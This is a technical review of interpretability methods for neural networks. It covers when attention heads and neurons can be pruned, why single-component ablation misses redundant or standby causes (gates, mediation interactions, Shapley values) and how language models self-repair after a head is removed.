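First-token attention is a better guide to which single heads can be removed from a model. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) zeroed heads one at a time in Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Removing a head with high first-token attention consistently left MMLU accuracy near the intact model's level. Removing a head with low first-token attention had more varied effects and sometimes lowered accuracy. The harmless heads were mostly in the deeper layers, where Sok and colleagues suspect that the representation of the input is largely settled and many heads contribute nothing further. They acknowledge that they have no formal theory of why attention sinks concentrate there.

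### Dormant neurons in reinforcement learning

An earlier version of the case for removal comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, scored each neuron by its average activation relative to its layer:

$$s_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{x\in D}\,|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k}\mathbb{E}_{x\in D}\,|h_k(x)|}$$

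Here $h_i(x)$ is neuron $i$'s activation on input $x$, $D$ is the set of inputs and $H$ is the number of neurons in the layer. A neuron is $\tau$-dormant if its score is at most $\tau$. Suppose a layer has four neurons with average activations of 2, 1.5, 0.5 and 0. The layer's average is 1, so each neuron's score equals its average activation, and only the last neuron is dormant at $\tau=0.1$. This is a narrower sense of "dormant" because the score measures only how strongly a neuron activates, not its effect on the output.

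Sokar and colleagues found that in agents learning to play Atari games, the share of dormant neurons rose steadily during training, and neurons that became dormant tended to stay dormant. When the researchers deleted every neuron they found dormant during training, the agents played just as well.

Neurons seem to go dormant mainly because the agent's learning targets shift as its estimates of future reward change. In an image-classification experiment, the share of dormant neurons fell while the labels stayed fixed and jumped whenever the experimenters shuffled them.

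The silent neurons still took up capacity that the network could have used for learning. Most of these neurons, like unit C in the toy network, have a zero gradient whenever they are silent, so ordinary training can't revive one that is silent on every input. Sokar and colleagues propose a remedy, ReDo, which gives each dormant neuron new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. The neuron then activates again without disturbing the current output, and training can build up its outgoing weights as needed.

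Atari agents' performance usually collapses if they make too many updates per step of play, but agents with ReDo avoided the collapse and even benefited from the extra updates. ReDo discards whatever a dormant neuron had learned, so its success fits the view that dormant neurons hold nothing of value.

Later studies dispute how to decide which neurons to reset. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations!*, tested ReDo on a newer architecture trained to make a simulated dog walk. ReDo reset many neurons that were still learning and missed many that had stopped learning. They instead scored each neuron by the size of the loss gradient at that neuron, and resets based on this score worked better. *PRIME* (2026), a study of agents for drone-based emergency communication networks, found that in three of four hidden layers, more neurons had near-zero activations than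 near-zero gradients. Some quiet neurons were therefore still changing, and resetting them would have discarded that progress.

Another approach is to leave connections out of the network. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that large networks missing many of their connections kept learning without resets.

### Heads that are silent only on some inputs

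The dormant neuron score is an average over a chosen set of inputs $D$, and *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that changing $D$ can change which neurons count as dormant. Which attention heads count as dormant can also depend on the inputs, and this is the most direct objection to deleting them.

In Llama 2-7B, head 25 of layer 16 attends to a sink token on Wikipedia text and to other tokens on GitHub code. When Guo and colleagues zeroed the head, the model's loss barely changed on Wikipedia but rose significantly on code. An experimenter who tested only prose would have removed a head that the model relies on for code. Guo and colleagues chose this head because its pattern was easy to interpret, but they report that many others depend on context in the same way.

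A head can also switch on and off within a single text. In one softmax experiment, a small transformer learned to predict sequences of characters in which the next character usually depends only on the current one, but after any of three trigger characters, it repeats the one before the trigger. The MLP learned the ordinary transitions and the only attention head learned the copying. Zeroing the head had no effect on the ordinary predictions but made the copying worse than a random guess. The trigger characters were common, so almost any test would have revealed the head's effect, but a rare trigger might never occur in a test set.

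Staying silent on certain inputs can be part of a head's function. Fesser and colleagues describe one kind of sink as a conditional "do nothing" operation and built a task that requires it. A single head receives random vectors. It must output zero if a vector $x$ points even slightly along a fixed direction $v^*$ (that is, if $x\cdot v^*>0$), and $x$ itself otherwise. Neither a permanently inactive head nor one that always copies its input can solve the task, because each handles only one of the two cases. The trained head solved it by learning to attend to a sink with a near-zero value vector when the correct output was zero.

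Zeroing this head on inputs where it should be silent would leave its output unchanged, so the test would show no effect. But the head still had to attend to the sink to produce the right output.

Fesser and colleagues found evidence of the same mechanism in trained image models by intervening on sinks with very small value vectors. Setting a sink's value vector to zero made little difference to the final representation, but replacing it with an ordinary token's vector or removing the attention to the sink was much more disruptive. Because attention weights must sum to one, a head that loses its sink has to attend to other tokens, and it copies their content into positions where it would otherwise have added nothing.

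Defenders of removal can reply that the heads removed can vary with the input. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose a new set of heads for each question, so a head like the one in Llama 2-7B could be zeroed on prose and left alone on code. But their result then supports only the weaker claim that a model can do without roughly an eighth of its heads on a given multiple-choice question, and doesn't identify an eighth that could be removed permanently. Their best score for choosing heads is also computed from each head's output, so a head has to run before anyone can tell that it wasn't needed.

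### What a removal test supports

Suppose an experimenter removes a set of components $S$ from a network $M$ and measures performance $m$ on inputs from a distribution $D$. If the result is good, it supports the statement

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[m(M_{\setminus S},x)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[m(M,x)\big]-\epsilon$$

where $M_{\setminus S}$ is the network without those components and $\epsilon$ is the loss that the experimenter will accept. In other words, the set is dispensable on those inputs by that measure. Changing any of these can reverse the result.

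Sok and colleagues removed whole sets of heads as well as single ones. They ranked the heads by their first-token attention on MMLU and pruned those at the top of the ranking. At a pruning ratio of 12.5%, performance on MMLU hardly moved, but the same models sometimes did far worse at solving arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) and writing short programs (HumanEval):

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
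|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, intact | 59.7% | 39.2% | 34.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B, pruned | 59.4% | 26.3% | 34.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, intact | 70.1% | 86.1% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, pruned | 69.0% | 31.7% | 54.3% |

The heads removed from Qwen3-4B seem almost useless on MMLU, yet the model loses 54 percentage points on GSM8K without them. They may be active on mathematical text and idle on exam questions, or small errors may accumulate, because a worked solution takes many predictions and an MMLU answer takes only one. If pruning added a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each of 100 tokens, only 37% of solutions would avoid one. The scores don't show which explanation is right. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues left generated text out of their tests partly because wrongly zeroing one head can corrupt all the text generated after it.

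How much pruning appears to harm a model depends on the measure as well as the task. When Sok and colleagues pruned Llama-3.1-8B at a ratio of 25%, its average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests fell from 67.3% to 63.1%. Its perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) on Wikipedia text rose from 7.71 to 20.55. The fairly modest drop in accuracy barely reflected how much worse the model had become at predicting ordinary prose.

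The same model also shows why results for single heads may not hold for sets of heads. Removing its high-attention heads one at a time had little effect on MMLU, but pruning at 25% lowered its MMLU score from 65.3% to 52.4%. Pruning this much may have removed some heads that mattered even on their own. But a set of heads can also matter when no single head in it does, because if two heads do the same work, performance may drop only when both are removed.

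## Why removing one component at a time misses standby causes

Long before anyone ablated a neural network, lawyers and philosophers knew that redundant causes can hide one another. The problem comes from the everyday test of whether one thing caused another.

### The but-for test and how it fails

The but-for test asks whether an outcome would still have happened without the supposed cause. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, states it for a system $M$ of variables linked by equations. A variable $X$ is a but-for cause of an outcome $\varphi$ if

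$$M\models\varphi\quad\text{and}\quad M_{[X\leftarrow x]}\models\neg\varphi\ \text{ for some value } x$$

The first condition means that the outcome happened. The second means that it would not have happened if someone had set $X$ to $x$ and let everything that depends on $X$ respond. Ablating a component applies this test with one choice of $x$.

Dyrkolbotn finds it hard to see how the but-for test could be wrong when it identifies a cause, but it misses too many causes. Suppose Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison, Julie gives him a full one, and Bob dies. He would have died even without Jane's half, so Jane is not a but-for cause. Whether Julie is one depends on what else she could have done. If she could have given nothing, Bob would have lived, so she is a but-for cause. If her only alternative was to give half a dose, the two halves would still have killed him, so neither woman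 is a but-for cause, even though both contributed to his death.

An ablation can also miss a cause if the replacement value, such as the component's mean, is still strong enough to produce the behaviour.

The test fails in two classic cases. In overdetermination, several causes act at once and each would have been enough alone. Mueller borrows an example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit the same bottle at the same moment. The bottle would have broken if only one of them had thrown, so neither throw passes the test. In preemption, one cause acts and so prevents another from acting. If Suzy's rock arrives first, it breaks the bottle, but her throw still fails the test because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if she had not thrown.

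David Lewis knew that his counterfactual theory faced such cases. He originally counted C as a cause of E if a chain of dependences linked them, even when E did not depend on C directly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, doubts about how the theory handled preemption later led him to revise it fairly radically.

Mueller argues that both failures also occur in interpretability, because ablation and patching rely on the same counterfactuals. A downstream unit that saturates is enough to produce overdetermination. Suppose two neurons each add 6 to the input of a unit with an S-shaped logistic response, and the input is −3 without them. The unit's output is 0.9999 with both neurons on, 0.953 with one on and 0.047 with neither. Removing one neuron therefore lowers the output by only 0.047, while removing both lowers it by 0.952.

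The two neurons may respond to different things. One might detect geographical terms and the other political terms, and both might help to predict country names. They would look interchangeable on a narrow set of questions, so Mueller recommends testing on more varied data.

Some kinds of computation may be more redundant than others. If so, missing a few components to keep the search manageable would bias the whole picture of how a model works. Mueller argues that partial causes can also be missed, even though effects in a neural network come in degrees, because researchers usually discard every component whose effect falls below some threshold. He concedes that in 2024 nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push towards the same output, their effects more often add up, so an experimenter can detect each one separately.

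### OR, AND and ADDER gates

How often removing one component at a time misses a cause depends on how the components combine. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a later component can combine its inputs. An OR gate fires if at least one input is on, an AND gate fires only if all are on, and an ADDER gate sums its inputs.

Take two inputs that are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Changing one input at a time gives:

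| Gate | Clean output | After noising one input | Corrupted output | After denoising one input | Which test detects the inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Denoising |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Noising |
| ADDER | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Both |

Noising one input of an OR gate does not change the output because the other input is still on. Likewise, denoising one input of an AND gate has no effect because the other input is still off. Chen and colleagues state as a corollary that noising can recover all the inputs of AND and ADDER gates but not of OR gates, while denoising can recover all the inputs of OR and ADDER gates but not of AND gates.

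Most circuit searches use noising, and their results on OR gates depend on the type of search. A greedy search tests connections one by one and permanently removes those whose removal does no harm. Removing the first input to an OR gate has no effect but makes the second essential, so the search keeps the second. The order of testing therefore determines which input it keeps. A search that learns a mask over all the connections also tends to keep one input, but the mask's starting values determine which.

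Gradient estimates miss both inputs. With $s=A_1+A_2$, Chen and colleagues build the gates from simple threshold functions:

$$\text{OR}=1-\max(0,\,1-s),\qquad \text{AND}=\max(0,\,s-1)$$

In the clean run $s=2$, where the OR function is flat, so the estimated effect of each input is zero.

The gates are also why a circuit can be faithful, meaning that it performs well on its own, and still be badly incomplete. A complete circuit, as Chen and colleagues use the term, contains everything that matters to the behaviour, so deleting it from the model destroys the behaviour. If the behaviour comes from a single OR gate, a circuit with only one of the gate's inputs is fully faithful. But deleting that circuit leaves the other input in the model, and the behaviour survives.

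A second corollary gives the smallest set of connections that meets each standard:

| Standard | OR gates | AND gates | ADDER gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best faithfulness | any one connection | all | all |
| Best completeness | all | any one connection | all |

Chen and colleagues combined noising and denoising in three kinds of search on GPT-2 small. Deleting a circuit found by the combined method damaged the model more than deleting one of equal size found by noising alone. The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. For circuits with 1,000 connections on the IOI task, adding denoising reduced the average number of differences between two circuits by about 90 for the learned mask, 22 for the greedy search and 5 for the gradient method. The gradient method's circuits already varied little under noising alone, because the method then misses every OR connection in every run.

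They then labeled a connection as part of an AND gate if only noising detected it, an OR gate if only denoising did, and an ADDER gate if both did. As a check, they removed one or two connections into the same component. Removing one OR connection had little effect, removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one, and removing two ADDER connections did much more damage than removing one. The result for single OR connections was partly built in, because connections got that label only if noising failed to detect them. The labeling also assumes that the noising and denoising circuits have the same number of connections. If one is much larger, many ADDER connections are mislabeled.

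The resulting groups make sense for IOI. AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions, such as the duplicate token and previous token heads that an induction head needs, while OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the combined circuits are no more faithful than circuits found by noising, so for now the benefit is mainly theoretical.

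### A standby unit that neither patch detects

Both inputs of an OR gate are active in the clean run, which is why denoising can detect them. A standby unit is silent there. Let the input $x$ be 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Unit A copies the input, and unit B fires only if the input is on and A is off:

$$A=x,\qquad B=x(1-A),\qquad \text{output}=\max(A,B)$$

| Run | A | B | Output |
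|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean, B noised | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted, B denoised | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean, A noised | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, A and B both noised | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, B forced to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

B is 0 in both runs, so noising or denoising it replaces a zero with a zero. If A is removed first, noising B lowers the output from 1 to 0, which reveals B's influence. Forcing B to 1 in the corrupted run also reveals it. Forcing B to 1 in the clean run would not, because A has already raised the output to 1.

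Forcing B shows only that B can drive the output. Removing A also shows that B switches on by itself when A is missing, although no input to this network gives $x=1$ with A off.

Mueller writes that in cases of preemption, a simple ablation would find the active cause and miss only the standby. That is true if the standby is weaker. For example, if the standby, B, could raise the output only to 0.6, removing the active cause, A, would lower it from 1 to 0.6. But if B can fully replace A, noising either unit by itself has no effect, and an experimenter who relied on noising alone would miss both.

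Patching a connection instead of a whole unit sometimes reveals a standby cause. In the corrupted run, an experimenter can send the clean input to B alone. B then receives $x=1$ while A is still 0, so B fires and the output rises to 1. But Chen and colleagues used a greedy search that works backwards from the output. It would first discard B's connection to the output, which carries 0 in both runs. After that, nothing sent to B could affect the output.

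The standby network also shows that dependence is not always transitive. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. He ducked because of the boulder and survived because he ducked, but it would be odd to say that the boulder saved his life, since he would also have survived without it. In the network, removing A makes B fire, and B's firing preserves the output, but the output is the same with or without A.

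An experimenter can avoid this problem by measuring B itself, which changes from 0 to 1 when A is switched off, even though the output stays the same. Mueller did something similar in Pythia 70M. An earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists included a feature (a learned direction in activation space) that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing in the circuit fed into that feature. When he measured effects on the feature instead of on the answer, he found a series of earlier features that detect particular numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences. However, a search for everything that affects a later component can return far more parts than anyone could interpret.

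He also recommends both removing active components and injecting high activations into inactive ones. Injection would reveal B, provided A is off during that run.

### Direct, indirect and interaction effects

Noising and denoising disagree on the gates because each measures a component's effect with the rest of the network in a different state. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) quantifies the disagreement with mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that divides an effect among the routes it takes.

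Write $a$ for the clean input, $a'$ for the corrupted input and $M$ for the component under test. $Y(a)$ is the output of an ordinary clean run, and $Y(a,M(a'))$ is the output of a clean run with the component's corrupted activation patched in. Noising measures the natural indirect effect (NIE), and denoising measures the pure indirect effect (PIE):

$$\text{NIE}=Y(a)-Y(a,M(a'))$$

$$\text{PIE}=Y(a',M(a))-Y(a')$$

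The difference between them is the interaction effect (INT), the part of the component's measured effect that depends on the state of everything else:

$$\text{INT}=Y(a)-Y(a',M(a))-Y(a,M(a'))+Y(a')$$

Therefore, $\text{NIE}=\text{PIE}+\text{INT}$. The rest of the network contributes the pure direct effect (PDE), $Y(a,M(a'))-Y(a')$, which is the effect on the output when the input change acts only through routes that bypass the component. The total change in the output is $\text{PIE}+\text{PDE}+\text{INT}$.

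For one input of each gate, and for the units of the standby network, the values are:

| Component tested | NIE (noising) | PIE (denoising) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR input | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| AND input | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER input | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unit A, with B on standby | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Unit B, on standby | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the OR gate the formula gives $0=1-1$, and for the AND gate it gives $1=0+1$. The last row shows a limit of the method. A perfect standby unit has no interaction effect because its activation is the same in both runs.

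No choice of component in a transformer avoids the issue. The residual stream carries the outputs of earlier layers around every head and MLP, so each has a bypass, and later layers combine what the component wrote with what the bypass carried. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the size of the interaction depends on how much the change of input alters each of these and on how strongly the rest of the network curves. If $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ are the changes in the component and its bypass, and $\Psi$ gives the output as a smooth function of the stream $z$, then

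$$\text{INT}=\delta_M^{\top}\bar H\,\delta_B,\qquad |\text{INT}|\le\|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max_z\|\nabla^2\Psi(z)\|$$

Here $\bar H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\Psi$, averaged over the region between the four runs, and the maximum is taken over the same region. For a one-dimensional example, let the output be $z^2/2$, whose second derivative is 1 everywhere. If the new input raises the component's contribution from 0 to 3 and the bypass's from 0 to 2, the four outputs are 12.5 (both raised), 4.5 (component only), 2 (bypass only) and 0 (neither). The interaction is $12.5-4.5-2+0=6$, which equals $3\times2$. If the output were linear in $z$, the interaction would be zero however large the changes.

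This matters because researchers use noising scores to rank components. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads in several models by noising and by denoising. They then compared the two rankings using rank correlation, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation.

| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI, with the names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
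| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than (choosing a later year) | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI, with no name repeated | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, with no name repeated | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The two prompts in the agreement task differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, so the two runs are nearly the same and the bound keeps the interaction small. When the prompts differ more, the rankings diverge.

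Using similar prompts only partly solves the problem, because it can remove the contrast that reveals a mechanism. Noising ranks induction head 5.5 second when the corrupted IOI prompt has no repeated name, but when both prompts contain a repeated name, none of the circuit's four induction heads ranks in the top 26.

Denoising also misses heads in the same circuit. It ranks eight of the nine duplicate token, previous token and induction heads outside the top 26, while noising ranks all nine inside. In a corrupted run with no repeated name, most of the other heads that use their signals have no useful input. Noising undervalues name mover 9.9, which has the largest PIE of any head, 2.575, and an interaction of −2.281. These add up to an NIE of only 0.294, which ranks it twelfth. Four backup heads also fall from ranks 4–12 under denoising to ranks 15–128 under noising, although for three of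 them removing the name movers hardly changes their effect. A negative interaction therefore can't be used to identify which other components a head overlaps with.

Common benchmarks may hide the problem. In 99 of 129 transformers compiled from known programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found almost no interaction between any component and its bypass on any input. The compiler gives each program variable its own directions in the residual stream, so the two effects usually add. A search method could do very well on these models and still miss redundant heads in GPT-2.

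### When removing more does less damage

Even complete single-component scores don't predict what happens when an experimenter removes several components together. If $Y(C)$ is the output of the clean run after noising every component in a set $C$, and $Y(\varnothing)$ is the ordinary clean output, then

$$Y(\varnothing)-Y(C)=\sum_{M\in C}\text{NIE}(M)+\sum_{T\subseteq C,\ |T|\ge 2}\text{xINT}(T)$$

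The second sum contains a cross-interaction for every pair, triple and larger group in $C$. In the OR gate, each input has an NIE of 0 and removing both lowers the output by 1, so the cross-interaction is 1. The standby pair gives the same values, so the cross-interaction is the first of these quantities to reflect unit B's influence. In the AND gate, each input has an NIE of 1 but removing both lowers the output by only 1, so the cross-interaction is −1.

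Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a large cross-interaction on 1,000 IOI prompt pairs. Ablating the circuit's 26 heads reduced GPT-2 small's logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads reduced it by only 3.68. The larger ablation reduced the logit difference less on 860 of the pairs.

The 118 heads outside the circuit explain this. With the circuit intact, ablating them lowered the logit difference by 1.44, so on balance they helped. With the circuit already ablated, ablating them raised it by 1.08, so they had been pushing towards the wrong name. The difference between the two effects, −2.52, is the cross-interaction. A single importance score can't describe these heads, because the sign of their contribution depends on whether the circuit is intact.

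Vaidyanathan and colleagues think researchers should report interactions alongside the other effects, as epidemiologists do, rather than try to eliminate them. One study of a stomach infection found that alcohol promoted it in younger people and protected against it in older ones. An average over all ages would have hidden both effects.

### Sharing the credit with Shapley values

Neuroscientists faced the same difficulty with lesions, or deliberate damage to parts of a nervous system. Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003), in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, concluded that even simple neuronal systems require experiments with multiple lesions. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, then proposed using such experiments to give each component a single score based on the Shapley value,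 which game theorists devised to divide a group's earnings among its members.

Let $v(S)$ be the network's performance when the components in $S$ are intact and the experimenter has removed the rest. Starting with everything removed, restore the components one at a time in some order and record how much each adds when it returns. A component's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over all $n!$ possible orders:

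$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\Big[v\big(S_i(R)\cup\{i\}\big)-v\big(S_i(R)\big)\Big]$$

where $S_i(R)$ is the set of components that come before $i$ in order $R$. With two components there are only two orders:

| Component | Added when restored first | Added when restored second | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR input | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| AND input | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| ADDER input | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit B, on standby for A | 1 | 0 | ½ |

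Each OR input receives half the credit, whereas noising gives it none. The values always sum to the intact network's performance minus the performance that remains with everything removed. A component that adds nothing to any set receives zero. The method can therefore distinguish a standby unit from a useless one, which no measurement of the component alone in the intact model can do.

OR inputs and AND inputs get the same Shapley value, so it doesn't show whether two components can replace each other or both have to work. Distinguishing these cases requires pairwise results. In *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005) examined how nematode worms find their way towards chemicals. For three of the four attractants they analysed, the sensory neuron pair ASE contributed less when another pair, ASH, was intact than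 when ASH was gone. ASH's own Shapley value was negative, meaning that the worms did better without it on average.

The scores also cannot distinguish overdetermination from preemption. Removing A, B or both gives the same outputs in the standby network as removing the corresponding inputs of an OR gate, so B receives half the credit for an output it did not help produce in the intact run. Dyrkolbotn argues that one should treat a possible cause as preempted only if there is independent evidence of preemption. An experimenter can easily get that evidence in a neural network by checking that B's activation is 0 until A is switched off. Lesion scores measure what a component contributes across many damaged versions of a network, which can differ from what it contributed to a particular answer.

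If components are restored in random order, on average half of the others are still missing when a given one returns. A score for one of GPT-2 small's heads would therefore come largely from networks missing dozens of heads, whose internal states may be unlike any from training.

### The cost of testing combinations

If $k$ components can each do a job alone, removing fewer than $k$ of them never affects the output. Tests of pairs reveal two redundant heads but not three. The number of sets to test in GPT-2 small grows quickly with their size:

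| Heads removed together | Number of sets |
|---|---|
| 1 | 144 |
| 2 | 10,296 |
| 3 | 487,344 |
| Any number | about $2.2\times10^{43}$ |

Testing every triple of attention heads in GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompts would take about 487 million runs. The model also has 36,864 MLP neurons, which form about 680 million pairs. Computing an exact Shapley value for one of $n$ components requires measuring performance for all $2^n$ subsets, and computing the exact cross-interactions of a set with $n$ components requires just as many measurements.

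One shortcut is to measure some combinations and predict the others. The worm study covered eight pairs of neurons, which allow 256 combinations of lesions. Kaufman and colleagues had measurements for 31 of them and estimated the rest by regression. On measurements left out of the fit, the regression explained 65–80% of the variance, depending on the attractant. They argue that the Shapley values should be more accurate than the individual predictions, since errors tend to cancel in an average. But errors cancel only if they aren't biased in one direction, and a regression fitted to few examples of a particular kind of redundancy could easily underestimate it every time.

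*Neuron Shapley* (2020) reduces the computation needed by sampling. It uses a multi-armed bandit algorithm to estimate the Shapley values of filters in large image-recognition networks, choosing which filters to sample next based on the results so far.

In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026), Tomaszewski tested how much a limited number of experiments on pairs of components can reveal about a synthetic network whose structure he had designed. He trained a model to predict the effects of untested interventions. Raising the number of pair tests from 4 to 56 cut the model's average error from 0.0335 to 0.0148. The method recovered redundant pairs well but did not reliably find pairs whose members work only in combination. Choosing pairs with a heuristic was no more efficient than choosing them at random.

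Mueller points out that preemption is easier to search for than overdetermination because a researcher can remove the components already known to matter and check whether others begin to affect the output. Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers this way, by removing all three name movers at once.

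## The view that dormant backups take over when a component is removed

GPT-2 small still gives the correct name a higher probability than the wrong one on the indirect object identification (IOI) task after all three name mover heads are removed. Wang and colleagues attributed this to backup name mover heads and listed eight of them. Researchers who hold this view think many language models contain such backups. If they are right, a test that removes one component at a time underestimates the influence of both the component it removes and the one that replaces it.

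### From backup heads to the Hydra effect

Researchers first found backup name movers in one small model performing one task. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues reported similar compensation on a larger scale and called it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Rushing and Nanda (2024) recount this history in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. McGrath and colleagues removed entire layers while a model processed factual statements from the CounterFact dataset, and later layers changed their outputs in ways that offset part of the loss.

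Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual statements are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda therefore removed individual attention heads and used ordinary text, thinking the smaller intervention might give a cleaner pattern.

### Measuring self-repair

Part of the right token's logit comes straight from what a given head writes into the residual stream. This part is the head's direct effect (DE). If no later part of the network responded to the head, removing it would lower the logit by exactly that amount. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the gap between the actual change and the change in direct effect:

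$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. The experimenter replaces its output with one from an unrelated text, which has a direct effect of about zero, so $\Delta\text{DE}=-0.5$. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$, and the rest of the network has made up 60% of the loss. If the logit falls by 0.7, self-repair is −0.2, which means the removal also made later components contribute less to the logit.

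The formula covers only a head's direct contribution to the answer, so it can't measure the repair of heads like the S-inhibition heads, which work by changing where later heads attend.

Rushing and Nanda applied the measure to every head in Pythia-1B, an open model, on a million tokens of its training text. For many heads, removal lowered the correct token's logit by less than the head's average direct effect. The same was true of models of other sizes and families. Because each head matters on only a few tokens, they also looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers showed repair on those tokens as well.

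The repair was rarely complete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the original effect, so the model predicted the right token better without the head than with it. Head 20.14 in Pythia-410M had substantial direct effects, but their size had no clear relation to the effect of removing the head. A simple rule, such as "later layers restore 70% of any head's effect", doesn't fit these data.

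When repair is incomplete, circuit searches can often still find a head that has lost even half of its measured effect, because a few components usually matter far more than all the others. Searches are less reliable for borderline heads, which they may include or exclude depending on how much of the heads' effect the rest of the network restored.

### Repair by normalisation

Heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B also showed self-repair, even though no backup could have switched on after them. Pythia runs the heads and MLP in each layer in parallel, so only the final normalisation comes after a last-layer head.

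The normalisation itself accounts for the repair. Let $S$ be its divisor in the ordinary run and $S'$ the divisor after the head's removal. For a last-layer head,

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

If the removal shortens the residual stream, $S'$ is smaller than $S$, and the division enlarges everything that remains. For example, if the right-token logit is 15, the direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, the first term adds 0.3 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the direct effect, which looks like repair.

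Rushing and Nanda suggest that the stream usually shrinks because a head with a large direct effect tends to write in the same direction as other components that favour the same token. They checked this on a last-layer head of Pythia-160M, again using the 2% of tokens where the head mattered most. The divisor fell on 91% of these tokens under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zeroing another last-layer head could even raise the right token's logit when that head had been supporting the token.

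Repair by normalisation averaged roughly 30% of a head's direct effect over tokens, across many layers. Rushing and Nanda had to cap each token's figure between 0 and 100% to get a usable average, and they treat the result as a sign that the mechanism matters rather than as a precise estimate. This repair matters less for a logit difference than for a single logit, because rescaling enlarges the wrong answer's logit too. Rescaling by a ratio of 1.02 adds 0.3 to a logit of 15 but only about 0.05 to a logit difference of 2.57.

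### Repair by anti-erasure

Later components often cancel part of what earlier ones have written, which McGrath and colleagues called erasure. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the right token's logit and a later neuron, responding to the head, subtracts 0.7. Without the head, the neuron subtracts nothing, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1.0, and self-repair is 0.7. Rushing and Nanda call this kind of self-repair anti-erasure.

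To find the neurons responsible, they removed a head just before the last MLP of Pythia-160M, kept the tokens on which that MLP repaired the most, and picked the neuron that contributed most to the repair on each. Choosing neurons this way guarantees that their effect rose after the removal, but not what it was before. Most had been suppressing the correct token and suppressed it less after the head was removed.

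A few neurons can do much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each layer, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens tested. Which neuron this was depended on the text. In the Pythia-160M experiment, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons also changed slightly, but their changes largely cancelled out.

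Neither mechanism involves a dormant component. Normalisation rescales what was already there, and an anti-erasure neuron is active before the removal and becomes less active after it. The rival view, that the compensation was already present as opposition to the removed signal, builds on cases like the neuron's. Rushing and Nanda say they first assumed models repaired themselves by design, and that the normalisation result made them more cautious. They suggest that some repair may be a side effect of putting a network into states it never reached in training, but they don't extend this explanation to all repair.

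### Why a network might contain backups

Nobody removes name movers from a model in ordinary use, so it isn't obvious why training would produce replacements for them. Rushing and Nanda speculate that the iterative inference hypothesis explains this. Under this hypothesis, the residual stream holds a running guess at the next token, which each layer improves. Several heads in different layers can then do the same job. The first to receive the relevant signal does the job and writes a second signal that keeps the others from repeating it. If that head is removed, the original signal is still in the stream but the inhibiting signal is missing, so a later head does the job.

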